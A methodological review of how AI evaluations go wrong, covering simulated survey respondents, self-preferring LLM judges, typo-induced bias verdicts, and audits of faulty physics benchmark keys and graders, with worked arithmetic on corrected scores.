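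In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three models predict how people in 66 countries and regions would answer the World Values Survey. They read the predictions both from the probabilities of the answer letters and from percentages that the models wrote out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the written percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and the letter probabilities 0.77 to 0.80. But the two methods gave different top answers on 37% of the questions, so the written percentages often describe answers that the model wouldn't give if asked the question directly.

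A good match can also be an accident. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the percentages one model wrote, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. The model tends to write flat distributions, and any flat distribution would have matched because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

Asking for the distribution isn't always better than sampling individual answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that it brought most general-purpose models closer to human data, but that models trained specially to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, came second when sampled and last when it had to describe the distribution, so whether it represents people well depends on which of the two the evaluator wanted.

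### Judges that prefer their own answers

LLM judges often choose their own answers over other models'. This could be favouritism, or their answers could be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by using maths, coding and multiple-choice questions, where answers could be checked for correctness. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

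On maths pairs with one right and one wrong answer, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the judge's own answers were seldom wrong. For example, if its answer is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, then 960 of its 994 votes for itself are correct (97%), but it has also chosen 85% of its own wrong answers.

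Even those 34 votes may not be favouritism, because a judge that got a question wrong may not know the right answer and might accept a wrong answer from any model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra votes the judge gives its own wrong answer, compared with the other model's, count as self-preference.

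| Judge and test | Average probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers, in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained, but the share varied by judge. The small Llama model showed no favouritism here, while about a third of the effect remained for the larger models, which people would rather use as judges. The larger models made few mistakes, so their figures are based on few questions.

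The bias that remains may still not be a preference for *itself*. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text usually is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had picked each set, and returned when a label named the judge as the author, even if the label was false. Hiding who wrote each text therefore removes the effect of labels, but not the preference for predictable text.

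When there is no checkable answer, the result can depend on how self-preference is defined. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, a GPT judge called Terra appeared harder on itself than any other judge when self-preference was measured by scores, but it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. A judge that marks everyone harshly, but itself a little less so, could produce both results.

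### Models that know too much to pass for people

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents want them to make the mistakes people make. A correct answer can then count as an error, as with the digital twins in the Linda problem. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" after most of its simulated people gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

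*KnowledgeGain* (2026) simulated readers of science news and compared their answers with those of real readers. In the table, each row below the human one adds a change to the row before it.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answers directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Model plays a range of people | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Model has limited memory of the article | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
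| Model may say "I don't know" | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| Model gives a distribution of answers | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Giving the model a personality had almost no effect. Letting it say "I don't know" removed many of the surplus correct answers, but also reduced wrong answers to 8.5%. The model was now imitating ignorance rather than the mistaken beliefs that cause most human errors. Those mistaken beliefs mostly appeared once the model gave a distribution.

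The last step matters because predicting individuals and predicting a population require different strategies. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly, 25% give one particular wrong answer and 15% don't know. If an evaluator scores a model on how many individuals it predicts correctly, and the model can't tell them apart, its best strategy is to predict the correct answer for everyone, which matches 60% of them. Predicting answers at random in the human proportions would match only 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% on average. So the model that scores best on individuals predicts a population in which everyone answers correctly.

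Models can give too many correct answers even when the prompt clearly asks them to predict a person's answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) explicitly told the model to predict how "this same person" would answer, so misreading the task is an unlikely explanation for the excess. Models given only a person's age, income and other demographic details still answered too many finance and arithmetic questions correctly. Adding about 175 of the person's other survey answers brought the results closer to the human ones but didn't remove the problem. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) found that richer information about each person cut most distortions by about half but did not measurably reduce the tendency to be more rational than people.

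### Typos that add bias

An LLM judge can also create apparent social bias when it reads messy text. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with 3,822 responses to questions such as which of two named employees "lacked the stamina", when the story says only that one of them was exhausted by noon. Four judges classified each response as supporting the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then added typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation, colloquial particles such as "lah", or a combination, at five levels each, and had the judges classify the responses again.

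That makes 25 conditions. In all of them, adding up the four judges, more verdicts changed from "neither" to a named person (which the study calls fabricated bias) than the other way round (erased bias). The ratio ranged from 2.5 to 1 up to 9 to 1. The judges differed greatly, however. These are the counts at the level of noise that the researchers consider realistic:

| Judge | Typos: fabricated | Typos: erased | Combined noise: fabricated | Combined noise: erased |
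|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

The two weakest judges produced 85% of the bias fabricated in response to typos. Typos raised the share of responses that Llama called biased from about 45% to 51%, but barely changed GPT-5.4's share. In a few conditions GPT-5.4 and Gemma erased more bias than they fabricated, but chance could explain the difference each time. This evidence suggests that typos have little effect on a strong judge's verdicts.

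The 3,822 responses are far from independent because they come from only 42 questions, each repeated with 91 pairs of names. Ryu and colleagues therefore also counted by question. With combined noise, fabrication exceeded erasure on 41 of the 42 questions when Llama was the judge and on 39 when Qwen3 was. All the responses came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, because the others the researchers tried nearly always stayed neutral or nearly always picked someone. Responses chosen for their balance may be unusually ambiguous. Nobody checked whether the judges' verdicts on the clean text were right.

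"Fabricated bias" is also a convention. The study counts any choice of a named person as bias, without checking whether a stereotype would point to that person. For disability or age, a name doesn't indicate whether it would. BBQ's score would let picks in opposite directions cancel out, but this study counts them all. Of Llama's 288 new picks under combined noise, 258 were for the second option, which it already favoured on clean text, so much of the increase may come from a tendency to choose that option.

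### Choosing a convention and saying so

Developers can still pick a convention. A company that wants its customer-service bot to express no political opinions can fairly count any such opinion as a failure. An employer may require a screening tool to treat otherwise identical applicants identically. A model that breaks a rule it was given has made an error, even if other rules would have been reasonable. But the failure doesn't justify a broader claim, such as that the model holds left-wing views or can't recognise group differences.

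A model may still be socially biased after a mismatch is found, because the convention may have been hiding the bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) gave models a neutral option and found that, when they did choose a group, their preferences were nearly the same as under a forced choice. Suppose a model forced to choose picks the stereotyped group 75 times in 100 and the other group 25 times. Given a neutral option, it takes that 80 times and splits the rest 15 to 5. A BBQ-style score falls from 0.50 to 0.10, but the preference is still three to one and will reappear whenever a user insists on an answer. Similarly, the completions of Tam's Llama model were balanced, but the internal pattern that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text was still there after training, and strengthening it could make the model write partisan text. That is only one small model, but it shows why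 balanced output on 84 prompts can't rule out bias elsewhere.

Readers can judge which convention a result depends on only if the report gives the exact prompt and options, says which answer counted as neutral or correct and why, and publishes the count for every option, including refusals. Some measures need more:

- For a political test, the language, anything the prompt implied about the asker, and whether the model could decline to choose.
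- For a predicted opinion distribution, whose opinions it should match, and whether it came from letter probabilities, repeated answers or percentages the model wrote.
- For a judge's self-preference, how the researchers knew which answer was better, whether the judge could see who wrote it, and how often the judge chose other models' equally bad answers.
- For simulated people, whether the goal was to predict individuals or a population, and whether the real respondents had a "don't know" option that the model lacked.

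A bias score of 0.04 tells a reader little without the scoring rule and the answer counts. A report could include both in one more line: "On 1,000 stories that didn't give the answer, we counted only 'unknown' as correct; the model chose it 900 times, the stereotyped person 70 times and the other person 30 times." From this, a reader can work out that the model was 90% accurate, that its bias score was 0.04, and that when it named someone, it followed the stereotype 70% of the time.

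## Audit the errors and score again

The checks so far each look for one kind of fault. An audit applies them together to a sample of a model's answers, to find out how much of the measured error is the model's own. One way to run it is as follows:

1. Keep every output, with its prompt, its mark, and the versions of the key and the grader.
2. Draw a random sample of the answers that failed and another of the answers that passed.
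3. Give each question to someone qualified in the subject, without the key or the model's answer. They decide whether it has a definite answer and, if they can, work it out. They then see the key, after that the model's answer, and last of all the mark.
4. Have them record whether the question and key are sound and, separately, whether the model's answer is defensible.
5. Assign each failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark (the question or its key), and note any pass that should have failed.
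6. Correct the keys and the grader, and re-score every model's stored outputs. If a correction changes the prompt, run every model on it again.
7. Publish the old and new scores, the counts behind them, and the uncertainty.

Reviewers see the mark last because, if they know that an answer failed, they may go looking for a reason. They judge the question and the answer separately because the model's answer can be wrong on any reading of a question, even a faulty one.

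It also helps to correct one thing at a time. Xiao and Cai (2026) did this in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, using benchmarks that test whether a model can apply written rules to a case. On a set of 96 tax questions, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read "$259,487.13" as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the key was $259,487. Correcting the scorer raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 points for each of three models. On another tax benchmark, 27 of 300 keys were wrong because the program that produced them did not follow an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction came out negative. Xiao and Cai left the models' answers unchanged both times, so the correction must have caused the change in score.

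### Six physics benchmarks

Leading models were scoring poorly on physics benchmarks, although physicists who used them reported that the models were good at physics. To investigate this discrepancy, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited text-only questions with definite final answers from six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw mainly on existing exercises and exams. HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level challenges) consist of original questions by experts.

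On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had passed them. On the other four benchmarks, reviewers saw only questions the model had failed. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one attempt on the other two. Physics PhD students then reviewed the 250 questions that no attempt had passed.

| | Benchmark at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
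|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

The total of 308 cases mixes two kinds of count. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the original marks for individual questions weren't available, so nobody could count the grader's errors. The faulty questions in those two rows may also include some that the model had passed. In the other four rows, reviewers blamed the benchmark for 143 of the 250 failed questions (57%), the grader for 95 (38%) and the model for 12 (5%).

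A PHYBench question about four stacked balls shows how the grader could be at fault. It asks for the tension in a rope around the lower three, given that each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key has √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's expression. PHYBench's grader, which counts the edits needed to turn one expression into the other, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

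A CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical model of interacting spins, to three decimal places. It set the strength of the interaction to 1 but didn't specify whether that number multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction is a product of two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Ansari and colleagues repaired the question by writing out the formula for the energy.

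Some keys were wrong. An HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles between stars, and the key gives −√2. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be negative either. The reviewer confirmed the model's answer, 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three possible times, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the time couldn't be determined, and its answer was marked wrong.

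Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed about what was at fault on 56 of them. A third reviewer settled those cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, but 22 were about whether the model was, nearly twice the 12 errors finally attributed to it. Even if all 22 had been labeled model errors, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%.

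Two features of the review could have led it to undercount the model's errors. The reviewers saw the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review, and either could have swayed them. Ansari and colleagues also gave each case a single label, with benchmark errors taking priority, so a real mistake on a faulty question didn't count against the model.

### Why the passes need auditing too

Suppose a grader marks 600 of a model's 1,000 answers correct. An auditor reviews 100 of the 400 rejected answers and finds that 15 were correct. That suggests the grader wrongly rejected about 60 answers in total, which would raise the score from 60% to 66%. Because the audit only reviews rejected answers, it can't lower the score, however many wrong answers the grader accepted.

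Now suppose the auditor also reviews 100 of the 600 passes and finds 8 wrong answers. Let *p* be the measured score, *u* the share of passes that were really wrong, and *r* the share of failures that were really correct. Then:

corrected score = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 61.2%

With samples this small, the 95% interval is about 4 points either way, so 66% is probably too high. If 15 of the 100 passes had been wrong, the corrected score would have been 57%, lower than the score before the audit.

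Dropping faulty questions can also inflate a score if only the model's failures are audited. Suppose a test has 80 sound questions and 20 faulty ones. A model gets 56 of the sound questions right (70%) and happens to match the answer key on 10 of the faulty ones, so it scores 66% overall. An audit of the 34 failures finds the other 10 faulty questions, and dropping them raises the score to 66/90, or 73%. Dropping all 20 faulty questions would have given 70%.

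Auditors can also look for false acceptances by giving the grader deliberately wrong answers. One task that Xiao and Cai tested requires an agent to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The grader gave full credit to replies with the right totals even when they were wrong about whether the budget was enough. In another task, the prompt allowed at most an hour between consecutive requests, but the grader accepted gaps of up to 24 hours.

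### Where the physics gains came from

Nobody reviewed the 252 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol passed in the four failures-only audits, and some of them are probably faulty too. A model that guessed the answer key's time in the electron question would have passed, and that question would have stayed in the test.

Ansari and colleagues dropped the faulty questions from these four benchmarks instead of repairing them, so the scores before and after cover different questions. Dropping questions can raise a score even if the model's answers stay the same. On HLE-Physics, the old score of 47.3% is equivalent to 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If none of those were for the 86 dropped questions, the same answers would score 95.5/116, or 82.3%, on the rest. The middle column below gives this upper limit for each benchmark.

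| | Before | Same marks, faulty questions dropped | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | up to 82.3% | 78.7% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | up to 100% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | up to 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | up to 17.6% | 94.6% |

Dropping questions could account for the whole rise on HLE-Physics, so that result depends on whether the reviewers were right about the 86 questions. Those questions make up 43% of the set, compared with the 29% that FutureHouse reported for chemistry and biology, although the physics reviewers also counted unclear questions. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, dropping questions explains at most 5 points of the rise. The rest must come from better grading or from differences between runs, since the corrected scores come from a new pipeline with its own instructions to the model. Differences between runs are very unlikely to add 60 points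 or more, so the evidence against those two graders is strong.

Ansari and colleagues answer the objection about dropped questions by saying that GPT-5.6-Sol often solved them correctly and failed only because the answer key was wrong. The question about the stars is an example. This is a good reply to the suspicion that they removed whatever the model found hard. However, they don't say how often the model failed for this reason, and their reply doesn't address faulty questions that the model passed.

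Auditing only the questions that one model failed also makes it harder to compare models. The audit removed faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, but kept any faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed and Claude Fable 5 had failed. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 grew from a quarter of a point to three points, and this selection alone could have caused the increase.

The order on PHYBench changed completely:

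| PHYBench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first, but its lead over Gemini is only one attempt out of 348. The audit shows that the earlier 20-point gap was false, but it doesn't show which model is best.

### New references for CritPt

CritPt's official answers aren't public, so the reviewers derived their own. They covered 56 of the 70 challenges, repaired 19 and dropped two. GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 32.3% on all 70 in tests by Artificial Analysis. On the 56, it scored 82.6% before the repairs. Even if all of its earlier passes had been among those 56, its old score on them would have been about 40%. So at least 42 points of the increase come from the new reference answers, the new grading or the new runs. The repairs and the two exclusions added about five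 more.

Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation and point to the grading errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. That is plausible, but nobody has compared the new reference answers with the official ones. Only one reviewer worked on each challenge, and they could use AI tools as long as they verified the result. A reviewer who relied too much on a model could have copied its mistake into the answer key. CritPt's makers could settle much of this by checking the 54 new answers against their own.

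Some support comes from a separate audit by Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected set. Anthropic used a different model and judge and was testing its own product, but the two audits had different experts and both found that strong models do well once the questions are sound.

CMT-Benchmark provides the best evidence of the six. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, including those the model had passed. They repaired 29 and dropped only one. With the same grader before and after, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Part of that rise may come from clearer questions, because the repairs changed questions as well as answer keys. One question asked which of four statements about a quantum Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, were correct, but didn't specify the number of dimensions. The key was *a*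 and *c*, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered *a* and *b*. After the repair, both the key and GPT-5.6-Sol's answer were *a*, *b* and *c*.

These sets are also small, which leaves some uncertainty that the published scores don't show. With 116 questions, the 95% interval around 78.7% could extend as far as 7.5 points either way.

### Questions the model still missed

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 questions, 19 of them in HLE-Physics. On some, it found the right intermediate values but then gave a related quantity instead of the one requested. One question asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams used in particle physics. All four attempts found the factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, giving about 0.09 instead of 192. A diagram's contribution to a calculation is proportional to the reciprocal of its factor,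 so the model may have given the quantity that physicists more often need. The model could evidently do the physics, but the question was clear, so the answer was still wrong. On a problem about light from a sodium lamp, all four attempts used the wavelength that the question said to exclude.

In other misses, the model relied on a correct result where it didn't hold. In a problem about an exploding projectile, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the points where the fragments landed. The rule holds at a single instant, but the fragments can land at different times. In a condensed-matter problem, it accepted a claim that fails when electrons can't move between sites, a special case the question explicitly allowed.

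The model's share of the error also depends on whether one counts questions or attempts. The HLE-Physics audit found the model at fault on 8 of 98 questions, or 8%, but it covered only questions the model had failed every time, which excludes any that it sometimes gets right. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 426 of 808 attempts before the audit and 99 of 464 in the corrected evaluation. If the two runs are comparable, about 23% of the original failed attempts were on questions that survived the audit, and most of those failures were probably real errors.

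### Finding suspect questions from the marks

Expert time is expensive, so auditors often want to know what to check first. If many models have taken the same test, their scores can help.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. This makes sense if a single ability explains how the model does on every question. In the simplest version of that idea, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *z* correctly with probability

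P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*))

A model's chance of answering correctly rises with its ability on every question. A model that gets one question right is therefore more likely to get any other right, and no two questions should have negatively correlated marks. The method computes each question's average correlation with all the others and sends the questions with the lowest averages to an expert. Two related signals, one of which compares each question with the total score, flag partly different sets of questions, and none of the three finds every fault.

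A GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars shows how a fault produces the pattern. The answer is 7 dollars, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", even though prices in the question had two decimals. Passing therefore depended on how a model wrote the price, which has little to do with skill at maths. In a safety test, a prompt in heavy slang asked for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better, because a story about birds doesn't stereotype anyone.

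Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the checked questions were faulty. They recommend using scores from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. They also acknowledge that a sound question can look suspicious if it needs a different skill from the rest of the test.

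*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a more flexible curve:

P(match the key) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the key with probability *c*, and for the strongest this probability approaches a ceiling, *d*. The method fits the curve to each question twice, first with *d* fixed at 1, so that strong enough models always match the key, and then with *d* fixed at 0, so that they never do. If the second curve fits the marks better, the question is suspect. For example, if half of the weak models match a key but almost none of the strong ones do, the curve that rises to 1 fits badly and the curve that falls to 0 fits well.

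With 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, this method flagged 874 questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys, excluding questions where the choice between answers was subjective. A much simpler measure, how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%, so a team without a statistician could start with that. Both approaches work less well with few models. With only seven models, the curve-fitting method's precision among the top 100 questions fell from 98% to 71%.

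A weakness of that 95% is that an AI model, GPT-5.4, decided which keys were wrong after reading other strong models' arguments. When strong models share a misconception, a correct key looks wrong, as with the trick questions described earlier, and GPT-5.4 may well agree that it is wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspects, but this doesn't rule out errors shared by the whole group. Truong and colleagues' 84% is more trustworthy in this respect because people did the checking.

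Comparing many models can expose wrong answer keys that raise a model's score. An audit of that model's failures would miss them, because answers that match a wrong key are marked correct. Skywork-Reward V2 matched the suspect keys on preference questions 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen those keys in training.

These methods help an auditor decide where to look, but the share of faults among flagged questions doesn't measure how common faults are in the whole test, which still requires a random sample. Questions that every model gets wrong also need a separate check, because marks that never vary have no correlation with anything. The study of 114 models had 27 such questions.

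### When most of the error is the model's

Auditing the labels sometimes barely changes the score. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small classifier called Laya to make choices such as which department should handle a customer's message. It got 86.9% of 1,065 test items right. A separate AI model labelled the same items, and its labels differed from the answer key on 37 of them. Laya made 140 errors on average, and only 15 of those, or 11%, were on the disputed items. Counting either label as correct, which can only help Laya, raised its accuracy to 88.0%.

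Laya was wrong on 40% of the disputed items and 12% of the others, so the disputed items were a sensible place to look for faulty keys, but there were few of them. The 11% may be too low, because AI models produced every label, and an item entered the test only if a second, blind pass gave the same answer as the first. A mistake that all the labelling models shared wouldn't show up as a dispute.

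Reviewers in the physics audit attributed 5% of failures to the model, while here about 89% of the errors had no disputed label to explain them. Laya is a small model that makes many real mistakes on routine questions, whereas the physics reviewers examined repeated failures by one of the strongest models, on hard questions and with some very poor graders. Because the audits differ so much, neither figure is a good guess for another model on another test.

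### Check the repairs as well

Corrections can introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to check multiple-choice questions for flaws, including breaches of 19 rules that teachers follow when writing exams. It then compared some well-known benchmarks with their revised versions.

| Revision | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | The test became harder, as intended | Questions with a supposedly wrong option that is also correct: 10% to 22% |
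| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Questions with several correct answers: 18% to 4% | Questions with inconsistent grammar: 68% to 79% |

A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's extra answer options. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key says "zero", but one of the added options marked wrong is "does not change", which means the same thing. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to repair questions from TruthfulQA and told them which flaws to fix. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to about two-thirds, but the models introduced new flaws in 56% to 68% of the questions.

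*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) cautions that LLM judges produced these repair results and no expert confirmed them. The judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers on writing flaws, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The paper also warns that dropping flawed questions can change a test's subject matter and difficulty. It recommends repairing questions in place and running every model on the repaired versions.

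Fixing the scoring software can also introduce new bugs. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked five safety benchmarks by making small changes to the questions and measuring how the scores moved. To fix a bug, they wrote a new scorer that looked up the answers' probabilities in a short list of the most likely next words. When none of the answers was on the list, the scorer treated them all as impossible, so the measured effect of any change to the question was exactly zero. This error wasn't visible in the final figures, and Li and colleagues noticed it only because they looked at the raw probabilities after the rerun.

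To catch such mistakes, someone who didn't make the repair should check each repaired question the same way the originals were checked, without seeing any model's answer. A change to the grader calls for the two checks described earlier, which are reading a sample of the changed marks and scoring every model with both the old and new graders.

Evaluators should calculate the uncertainty of a correction from the change in each answer's mark, because both scores come from the same answers. Suppose re-scoring 1,000 answers turns 40 failures into passes and 10 passes into failures, so the score rises from 60% to 63%. Only 50 marks changed, and the 95% interval for the rise is about 1.6 to 4.4 points. An evaluator who treated the scores as coming from separate tests would get an interval from −1.3 to 7.3 points and might conclude that the correction had made no difference. The narrower interval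 accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the reviewers disagreed about some of the 50 changes, the report should also give the score with the original marks kept for those answers.
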